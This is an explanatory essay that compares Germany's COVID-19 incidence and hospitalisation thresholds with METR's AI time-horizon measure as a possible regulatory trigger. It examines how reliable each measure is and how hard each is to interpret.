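On 6 May 2020 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the 16 federal states agreed on a threshold of 50 new cases per 100,000 residents in seven days. Any district above it had to bring in a plan for restrictions immediately and keep it in place until incidence had stayed below 50 for at least seven days. The official English text, the Bundesregierung's *Telephone conference between Federal Chancellor Merkel and the Heads of Government* (2020), also sensibly allowed a district to restrict a single institution if the outbreak was clearly limited to it.

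Districts needed the exception within days. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that around 200 of the 1,200 employees at a slaughterhouse in Coesfeld had tested positive. Coesfeld has about 220,000 residents, so if those results had all arrived in one week, that workplace alone would have pushed the district's weekly incidence to about 90 cases per 100,000 residents.

The figure of 50 was based on contact tracing and was meant to mark roughly where tracing would start to fail. Local health offices phoned infected people, asked whom they had met, and told those contacts to stay at home. In April the federal and state governments had set a staffing target of at least one tracing team of five people for every 20,000 residents, according to the Bundesregierung's *Telefonschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2020). At an incidence of 50, each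 team would have ten new cases a week. If each infected person named ten contacts, the team would have to reach 100 people. Once a team falls behind, some contacts infect others before anyone calls them, which adds to the team's work.

Reintjes (2020), in the *BMJ*, confirms that the May decision was based on the expansion of tracing, but the choice of 50 was not a precise calculation. In a reply published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the Bavarian state parliament, the health ministry attributed the threshold to scientific and practical considerations, explaining that tracing becomes increasingly difficult above 50, or at the latest above 100. That range left plenty of room for bargaining. The Local's *How (and why) Germany tightened its target for lifting lockdown restrictions* (2021) recounts that Merkel's chief of staff, Helge Braun, had wanted 35, but the states thought that was too low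 and pushed for 50.

Experience that autumn gave the higher figure some support. On 7 October the chief officials of the federal and state governments reaffirmed it, saying they aimed to keep infection chains traceable and prevent an overload of the health system (Bundeskanzleramt, 2020). A week later Merkel and the state leaders concluded that above 50, health offices could trace every contact only with considerable outside help, if at all. The text of their decision is on the website of a member of parliament (Andreas Steier, *Konferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder*, 2020).

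### From 50 to 35 to 165

In November 2020 parliament wrote both numbers into the Infection Protection Act. Districts had to take broad measures above 35 and comprehensive ones above 50. The official reasoning was still that below 50, health offices could usually trace individual contacts, so severe restrictions on public life were not absolutely necessary.

Judges then asked whether the threshold of 50 matched what health offices could actually do. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) summarised their decisions in *Zum Inzidenzwert als Grundlage für Maßnahmen zur Abwehr der Corona-Pandemie* (2021). The higher administrative court in Lüneburg, which covers Lower Saxony, doubted the match, because legal limits on the offices' work probably ruled out complete tracing even below 50. But the offices had gained staff since the spring, and nobody had established how much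 more they could now handle. The court left the question for a full hearing.

Bavaria's constitutional court gave lawmakers more freedom, holding that they may weigh disputed evidence and act before scientists agree. The two courts' positions are compatible, since a government can act on uncertain evidence and still owe people a checkable reason for its threshold. Tracing capacity was a good reason of this kind, because anyone could count the staff and ask whether the threshold should move.

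The thresholds soon changed for other reasons. In February 2021 Merkel and the state leaders announced that more of public life would reopen once incidence fell below 35. The Local reported that many people felt the target had been changed. The Lüneburg court thought such a condition would probably be unlawful, because a threshold for lifting restrictions had to follow the real capacity for contact tracing and was not a "political number" for governments to settle by compromise. Three weeks after the announcement, when national incidence was still above 60, the same leaders agreed to let shops partly reopen at an incidence of up to 100.

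The emergency brake of April 2021 (*Bundesnotbremse*), the law behind the district curfews, kept 100 as the threshold for curfews and closures. It also required schools to stop teaching in person above 165, a threshold that an earlier draft had set at 200. At an incidence of 165, a tracing team serving 20,000 people would receive 33 new cases a week, more than three times its load at 50, so tracing capacity could no longer justify the threshold. The main purpose by then was to slow the third wave before it filled the hospitals. Parliament had kept incidence as the trigger, but now used it to predict hospital admissions rather than to measure the load on tracing teams.

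### When more testing means more cases

A case count depends on how many people get tested and who they are. In the first month of the 50 threshold, Baden-Württemberg's state health office warned that a district's incidence depends partly on how often the district tests and on outbreaks in institutions (Landesgesundheitsamt Baden-Württemberg, 2020).

*Evaluation der Rechtsgrundlagen und Maßnahmen der Pandemiepolitik*, the official evaluation of Germany's pandemic policy published in June 2022 by an expert committee (Sachverständigenausschuss nach § 5 Abs. 9 IfSG), cites studies that put the true number of infections at four to five times the reported number early in the pandemic and about twice the reported number from the autumn of 2020. A threshold of 50 reported cases per 100,000 people therefore corresponded to 200 to 250 infections in the spring and about 100 in the autumn, so it became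 at least twice as strict without any decision to tighten it.

The mix of people taking tests changed too. The epidemiologist Gérard Krause noted in November 2020 that the share of reported cases with symptoms had varied between 80% and 40% since the spring. His figures appear in *Zur Verwendung des Inzidenzwertes als Kenngröße für das Pandemiegeschehen* (2021), a second briefing from parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages. A hundred cases found mostly by screening people without symptoms probably lead to fewer hospital patients than a hundred found mostly in doctors' surgeries.

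Luxembourg tested more than its neighbours, and this counted against it. *Multisystem inflammatory syndrome in children during the first two years*, a medical study, describes the country's mass screening programme, which began in May 2020 and also covered people without symptoms. In mid-July Luxembourg's incidence exceeded 50 and Germany declared it a risk area, so travellers from Luxembourg had to show a negative test or go into quarantine. Luxembourg's government objected that the country was being penalised for testing so thoroughly. The objection was reasonable, although infections really were rising at the time. Suppose two countries each have 200 infections per 100,000 people in a week. If one finds a fifth of them and the other finds two fifths, their reported incidences are 40 and 80, and only the second crosses the threshold.

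A trigger based on reported test results creates an incentive to test less. AI developers would face the same incentive if a rule counted the dangerous capabilities they found without setting how thoroughly they had to search. Deliberate under-reporting is a separate problem, and Merkel dismissed that worry in May 2020, saying she trusted local officials (Associated Press, 2020).

Test positivity, the number of positive results divided by the number of tests, also depends on who takes the tests, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a city tests 1,000 people with symptoms and 60 are positive, for a positivity of 6%. If it then screens 2,000 healthy people and finds ten more infections, positivity falls to 2.3%, though the epidemic is the same.

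New York City had a related problem. In the summer of 2020 Mayor Bill de Blasio promised to close school buildings if the citywide seven-day average of test positivity reached 3%. Positivity reached that level on 18 November, and the buildings closed the next day. Random testing inside the schools had found positivity well below 1%, while state rules still allowed restaurants to serve customers indoors. On 29 November de Blasio dropped the threshold and announced that primary schools would start to reopen on 7 December, with weekly testing of pupils and staff, although citywide positivity was by then higher than when the buildings closed. The 3% rule gave parents a clear warning, but it was based on infection among people across the city who sought tests, when the decision depended on spread in classrooms.

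Random samples avoid most of these problems. The German expert committee describes a British survey that tested and questioned 150,000 people a month, whether or not they felt ill. The committee considered such surveys essential because they also find infections that would otherwise go unreported. Germany had no national equivalent, and its decision-makers relied heavily on reported cases throughout.

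### The same incidence with fewer patients

Vaccination weakened the link between cases and severe illness. Vaccinated people could still catch the virus, but they were much less likely to become seriously ill. Germany also vaccinated the oldest people first, so a growing share of cases were among younger people, who had always been less likely to need hospital care.

A district of 200,000 residents with an incidence of 100 per 100,000 has 200 new cases in a week. The hospitalisation rates here are illustrative.

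| | Before vaccination | After vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in a week | 200 | 200 |
| Share of cases admitted to hospital | 8% | 2% |
| Admissions | 16 | 4 |
| Admissions per 100,000 residents | 8 | 2 |

A threshold of 100 cases would lead to the same response in both weeks, though the first produces four times as many patients. After vaccination, the district would reach 16 admissions only at an incidence of 400. Officials could in principle have kept the case count and raised the threshold whenever the hospitalisation rate fell, but they would have needed a reliable estimate of that rate and a rule for updating the threshold.

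The link between cases and illness weakened gradually, which made it harder to say when the old thresholds had stopped working. Most people over 80 had received a vaccine by March 2021, yet the emergency brake a month later still counted cases at every age equally. The expert committee judged that incidence steadily lost value as an early indicator of illness as immunity changed. When cases rose to a record from October 2021, governments tightened restrictions only slightly, although they had imposed stricter ones at much lower incidences before. The committee compared the curves for incidence and strictness of measures over the whole period and could see no relationship between them, though it warned that the index of strictness was hard to interpret. The comparison suggests that officials had stopped treating a given incidence as having a fixed meaning.

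The Omicron variant weakened the link further in early 2022. Infections were milder, and the committee observed that hospitals avoided overload at much higher incidences than before. Deaths still rose again, because cases multiplied faster than the risk per case fell.

The harm associated with an AI capability threshold could fall or rise after the threshold is set. A model that can find flaws in software would do less damage once most organisations had patched their software, and it might do more if its users connected it to better tools. Its measured capability would be the same in both cases.

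### Half the admissions were missing

In September 2021 parliament amended the Infection Protection Act to make hospital admissions the leading measure. The case count remained among the other indicators for officials to consider, and the states could choose their own thresholds. On 18 November Merkel and the state leaders agreed on common thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 admissions per 100,000 residents in seven days. Above 3, many leisure venues could admit only people who had been vaccinated or had recovered from COVID-19. Above 6, some of these venues also required a negative test. Above 9, states were supposed to consider stronger measures, such as limits on private contacts.

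The new metric was closer to the harm, but its definition made it slow. The Robert Koch Institute counted each hospital patient under the date a health office registered the positive test, not the date of admission. Suppose a woman's test is registered on 1 December, she goes into hospital on the 9th, and the hospital's report arrives on the 12th. She counts toward the 1 December figure, which the institute published 11 days before it knew about her. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* notes that the institute defended this choice as a compromise between timeliness and data quality. According to *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*, reports also had to pass through several authorities, which added to the delay.

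The later corrections were large. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) covers the figures from November 2021 to April 2022. The value published on the day itself included only 50% to 60% of the admissions eventually counted in it. After 14 days it included about 85%. Additions made after 70 days still raised the figure by more than 3%.

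The thresholds applied to the first published value, with no later correction. At 55% completeness, a state whose true figure was 9 would have published about 5, below even the second threshold. Recent days always looked too low, so the raw curve could also appear to fall while admissions were rising.

The completeness of the first figures varied by state, so leaders could not correct for the shortfall by lowering every threshold by the same proportion. The first figure usually included more than 75% of admissions in Bremen, but less than half in Saxony and Hamburg. A published value of 3 therefore meant a final value of no more than about 4 in Bremen but more than 6 in Saxony, which was already past the next threshold.

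Reporting also became less complete when hospitals were under pressure. In mid-November 2021, Saxony's hospitals could not cope, and their reporting broke down just as the new thresholds were introduced. This made the published figure less reliable in the state that most needed a warning.

Germany had also used the first published value for case counts under the emergency brake. Because that value never changed after publication, the rules stayed predictable for businesses and residents. Wolffram and colleagues accept that a legal threshold needs this simplicity and that a complex statistical correction would be hard to write into law, but they argue that officials should look at corrected estimates for other purposes.

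Such corrections were available. Eight teams, including the Robert Koch Institute and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, estimated each day how many admissions were still missing. Across all the days they estimated, most of the models reduced the error in the raw figures by roughly 80%, and the best model reduced it by about 90% at national level. Almost all the models had uncertainty ranges that were too narrow, partly because they left out admissions reported after about 40 days.

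The replacement metric also counted people admitted for other reasons, such as a broken leg, if they had recently tested positive, and correcting for delay could not fix this. Germany had moved to a metric closer to severe illness, but it did so during a record wave, about eight months after most of its oldest residents had been vaccinated. The first figure missed nearly half of the admissions it was supposed to count.

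### The case for counting infections

People who defended incidence could point to this delay. Infections come before admissions, so a government that waits for hospitals to fill can no longer prevent many of the infections that will fill them further. Christian Drosten, the virologist who became Germany's best-known scientific voice on the pandemic, told a parliamentary hearing in May 2021 that reported incidence had so far tracked the burden of disease relatively well. He added that comparisons with the previous year had become difficult because the virus was now spreading through a different part of the population. The expert committee judged incidence much more harshly but agreed that the reporting system was very sensitive early in the pandemic and when cases were few.

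Measured by date of event, case counts may have given only a slightly earlier signal than hospital figures, about two days in the Swiss task force's estimates. In Germany, most of the advantage came from reporting, because it took another two weeks to get a hospital figure that was 85% complete.

The study of late admissions gives the defenders some support. The best individual model at national level was the only one that used case counts, although Wolffram and colleagues caution that it also allowed for longer delays than the others. It estimated the share of people testing positive who would be hospitalised, and used recent cases to predict admissions not yet reported. When Omicron arrived in January 2022, that share fell and the model predicted too many admissions. The model relied on the same assumption as every case threshold, that a given number of infections leads to a stable number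 of patients. The statisticians could correct their model within weeks by re-estimating the share, whereas a threshold written into law stays the same until somebody amends it.

Incidence was also easy for people to understand. Parliament's research service acknowledged that a single, comprehensible number makes it easier to define measures, and that each proposed alternative had its own drawbacks. The defence is convincing for 2020 and for using cases as an early warning afterwards. It is weaker as a reason to keep fixed case thresholds in 2021, when Drosten himself thought the relationship between cases and harm was changing.

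### Did the emergency brake work?

A well-chosen metric is of little use if the action it triggers does nothing. Germany's emergency brake is hard to evaluate because the law took effect nationwide at once, leaving no comparable districts outside it.

*Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) compares infection trends before and after the measures began on 24 April 2021, using average daily growth rates for six age groups in all 16 German states. It covers three periods: late March, when cases were growing quickly; the weeks around Easter, when growth slowed; and 24 April to 14 May. After 24 April, cases fell steeply and at similar rates everywhere, a much larger change than the slowdown around Easter.

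Hamburg was the exception, with no significant change after the brake (p = 0.98). It had introduced strict contact limits and a curfew three weeks earlier, so the brake added little there. During the Easter period, cases had also grown more slowly in states with strict contact rules than in states with moderate ones, and this difference disappeared once the federal rules applied. Both results would be expected if restrictions reduced transmission.

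They still don't prove that the brake caused the fall. Growth had begun to slow before the law, vaccination was spreading, and schools had changed how they tested children. Schuppert and colleagues answer some of these objections. Cases also fell sharply among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated, and the spring was unusually cold, which makes a seasonal decline less likely. But people may have become more careful as hospitals filled and politicians debated the law. The study also treats whole states as subject to the brake, although the restrictions applied only in districts above the threshold.

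*Measuring the effect of COVID-19-related night curfews in a bundled intervention* (de Haas, Götz and Heim, 2022) studied curfews alone and had a better comparison group. It compared counties in the state of Hesse during the second wave. All had the same other measures, but state rules required some to add a night curfew. The curfew had no statistically significant effect on the growth of incidence. This doesn't contradict the findings on the emergency brake, because a package of restrictions can work even if one part adds little. The study also covers only one state in an earlier wave, and the curfew may have had an effect too small to detect.

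The expert committee had no doubt that reducing close contact reduces infections. It found that lockdowns work best early, when few people have the virus, and become less effective as people tire of them. But the available studies did not allow a final judgement on which packages of restrictions worked, or how well. The effect of school closures remained unclear because schools had introduced several measures at once, while the evidence of harm to children was hard to dismiss. The government had therefore set a precise threshold of 165 for closing schools, although nobody could later measure the benefit of closing them.

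The evaluation committee first met in October 2021, long after most of the decisions it was judging. It complained that Germany had failed to collect suitable data from the start, and that the committee itself lacked the staff and time for a full assessment. Die Welt (2022) reported that some critics found the evaluation poor in quality, while others thought it finally showed what had gone wrong.

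Official inquiries continued for years. In November 2025 a Bundestag commission took evidence on the legal side of the pandemic, including *Das Staatsrecht in der Corona-Pandemie*, in which the law professor Schachtschneider (2025) raised constitutional objections to the restrictions. In September 2026 two German epidemiology societies, DGEpi and GMDS (2026), told an inquiry in the state of Brandenburg that they supported a review of how officials had made decisions. These inquiries can still examine how governments chose their thresholds, but it is too late to run the random surveys and controlled comparisons that would have shown what the restrictions achieved.

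## Reading an AI time horizon

The time horizon is closer to R than to a case count, because nobody observes it directly. METR gives an AI system a set of tasks, fits a curve to the results and reads the horizon off the curve. The horizon is expressed in hours of human work, so it is easy to picture and would be easy to write into a rule. But for two of the models METR measured in the winter of 2025–26, the top of the uncertainty interval was more than ten times the bottom.

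### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three engineers succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of those times, or two hours.

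METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks that have no reliable human time. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of its task set that METR used for most of 2026.

METR then connects the AI system to software tools, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and runs the system six times on every task in the main set. Each run passes or fails. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating before they calculate anything, and the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

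METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, this is the S-shaped logistic curve, on which the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to 20. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

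p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, values close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. At 50%, the bracket is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, so the horizon is 12 hours. At 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, so the horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. The model would therefore exceed an eight-hour threshold at a 50% success rate but fall far below it at 80%, and the rule's drafters might not have thought to specify the rate.

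At 99% the formula gives about 20 seconds, but METR publishes no such figure. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring 99% reliability would take roughly 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

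### The November 2026 update

METR has had to replace its tasks as models have improved. The original paper of March 2025 used about 170. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models on it. The new figures generally fell within the old uncertainty intervals. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that this set was nearly saturated as well, meaning that the best models passed so many of the tasks that their scores barely differed. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

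The current set includes much longer tasks. It dates from 20 November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its latest evidence on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with three to four times under the original paper's long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months.

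METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the results were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its own researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

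How much this weakness matters depends on the harm the trigger is meant to warn of. An attacker trying to break into a computer network knows at once whether the attempt has worked, so a benchmark of automatically checked tasks may be a fair guide to that danger. But in a research programme, someone has to choose which question to pursue and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. A threshold meant to warn of automated AI research could therefore be crossed well before models can choose research questions well.

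Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and the set has only a few judgement tasks, so METR can't easily predict how fast models will improve on them.

### Two models near the end of the scale

Two older measurements show what saturation does to the error. They are long out of date as records of what AI can do.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An eight-hour trigger would have fired for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.5, although eight hours lies inside both intervals.

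METR calculates these intervals by redrawing its task families, tasks and attempts at random, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. If a draw leaves out a few hard tasks, the horizon rises. This hardly matters for a model that fails many tasks of different lengths, because the remaining results are enough to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. For most earlier models, the error was a factor of about two in each direction. Opus 4.6 failed far fewer tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so very little data constrained the far end of the model's curve. The top of its interval was 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task.

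The gap between two models' time horizons is somewhat better known than either horizon, because unusually hard tasks in METR's set would lower both. Kwa still saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

A very noisy reading can still be worth acting on. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. She did not take the later 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 literally, but she concluded from it that her forecast had been much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, on its new tasks.

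A time horizon is least precise for the most capable model on the market, which is the model a policy trigger is meant to detect. Similarly, German hospital reporting during COVID-19 was least complete in Saxony when Saxony's hospitals were overwhelmed.

### One model, several horizons

The intervals cover chance in the choice of tasks. They don't cover METR's choices about how to analyse the results. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty term that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later that month another METR researcher, Barry, tested what other reasonable choices would have done, in a note for METR. These are some of the results for Opus 4.6:

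| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's published method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Same slope for every model | a little over 8 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell by three hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so the fitting procedure can accommodate occasional failures on them only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A developer that eliminated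 its model's occasional failures on short tasks could therefore see the model drop below a threshold on the 50% horizon.

Using one slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. It gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon almost a third shorter than the published one.

The gap between all tasks and private tasks came almost entirely from five public machine-learning problems in the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the result simply showed how much a few tasks can matter. For most other models, the gap was at most about 10%.

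The human times are noisy too. Barry calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at 40 hours could well take 10 or 160. The longest times are also likely to be overestimates, a case of regressional Goodhart, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry added more noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anything from zero to 60%.

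Nearly all of these changes make recent models look weaker, but a reanalysis from November 2026 makes them look stronger. METR ignores attempts in which the person failed. If three engineers finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the fourth attempt suggests that the task would take a typical engineer longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, which would lift a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours. Kwa had defended excluding these attempts, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

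Barry's alternative estimates mostly stayed inside METR's published intervals, and Barry still considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers, but it helps less when a regulator has to defend a particular number in court against a developer whose statisticians prefer another, such as 7 hours 11 minutes.

### When an hour is not a fixed amount of difficulty

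Nguyen and Fithian question whether longer tasks are always harder for an AI. METR fits its curve by assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks and the ability of 26 AI systems together. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but barely rose between about two and 30 minutes.

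A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours required a much larger gain. METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. The two statisticians' curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did, and some of their estimates for models in the affected range fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this flat stretch no longer affects the frontier. But nobody has comparable data for tasks that take weeks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty rises steadily across that range. If a regulator happened to set a threshold at the far end of another flat stretch, models could go from well below it to well above it with little change in what they can do.

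When they rescaled and plotted their estimates of each model's underlying ability, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart, and closer to it than their own improved time horizons were. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even if the conversion into hours is off. The ranking of models would then be fairly sound, but a legislator who chose a trigger of "40 hours" because it sounds like a week's work would be relying on the conversion into hours, which is the least secure part of the measure.

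### What the hours do not mean

Kwa wrote the January note because people kept misreading his chart. They most often mistake a four-hour horizon for the time an AI can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model might finish a task that takes a person four hours in less than one.

A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than that. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A 50% success rate usually combines tasks the model reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and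 Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, every attempt by a model at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent, so retrying a failed task often doesn't help.

The time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR's engineers start each task without knowing the code, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Someone who already knows it might need a fraction of the time, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

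Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

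In some fields, the time a task takes a human predicts AI success poorly or not at all, so there is no meaningful time horizon to put in a rule. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success at freelance software jobs and their price, which ought to reflect the hours involved. Kwa could not explain this result. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

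Very long horizons are the hardest to interpret. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Real projects that last months almost always involve other people, and none of METR's tasks at the time involved working with a person over several exchanges. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager or with none, and he thought the question had no right answer.

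### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how well the company's agents performed on real research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. Results varied widely by type of task: agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

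Both announcements can be true, since a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail most that take three hours. But they would give very different impressions to someone deciding whether a threshold had been reached.

If agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, their 50% horizon for this work is probably about that long or a little shorter. METR's update put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week. If that figure refers to 50% success, as METR's headline figures normally do, and both numbers come from similar models, METR's benchmark horizon is at least 10 to 20 times as long.

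In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, found a larger gap at 80% success. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he calculated workplace horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, as Faisal reports. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's workplace horizon had lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

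He inferred his long horizons from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR's measurements. Any error in that conversion therefore affects the ratio. Some of his ratios are higher still, at 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but they compare the companies' workplace data with an estimate for the whole frontier on 1 September, so they mix differences between models with differences between benchmark and workplace.

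Critics objected that the index might be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies Naam had data for, and that some of the workplace tasks might have been impossible. Naam addresses these objections in an addendum.

The last of these could matter a great deal at 80% success. METR removes broken tasks, but employees don't screen their requests in the same way. In the earlier example, h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible for anyone, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the data don't exist, the model must succeed on about 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of them all. The formula then gives an 80% horizon of seven minutes instead of 71, and a 50% horizon of between six and seven hours instead of 12. Impossible tasks at this rate could therefore account for a tenfold gap at 80%, but not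 for most of the gap at 50%.

There are also good reasons to expect a real gap. METR's tasks need clear instructions and an automatic check, and developers train their models extensively on tasks with those features. METR has found that its agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

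AI can have a substantial effect on work even when its workplace horizon is short, because people can give an agent the parts it does well, check the results and do the rest themselves. A heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Later that month, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot that measured the effect of AI help directly. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

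The pilot covered only one task, whose result was easy to measure. But if a government worries that AI will speed up AI research, an experiment like this measures that harm more directly than a time horizon does. Kwa says that to turn his own metric, the time horizon, into a speed-up, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and working by hand, and that the benchmark records none of this.

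### Is the trend sturdier than the readings?

Some critics think METR's chart should be disregarded entirely. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph*, one of the best-known critiques, focuses on the small pool of people whose task times the rest of the benchmark depends on. METR concedes much of the factual basis for this criticism in its own documents. Typically about four people attempted each task, most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times, and Kwa accepts that the best engineers would be faster than the ones METR hired.

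METR argues that these faults affect the readings much more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the rate at which horizons double would not change. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even fairly large errors have little effect on the slope. Kwa remarked that the main result is the same whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

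The November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports him. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

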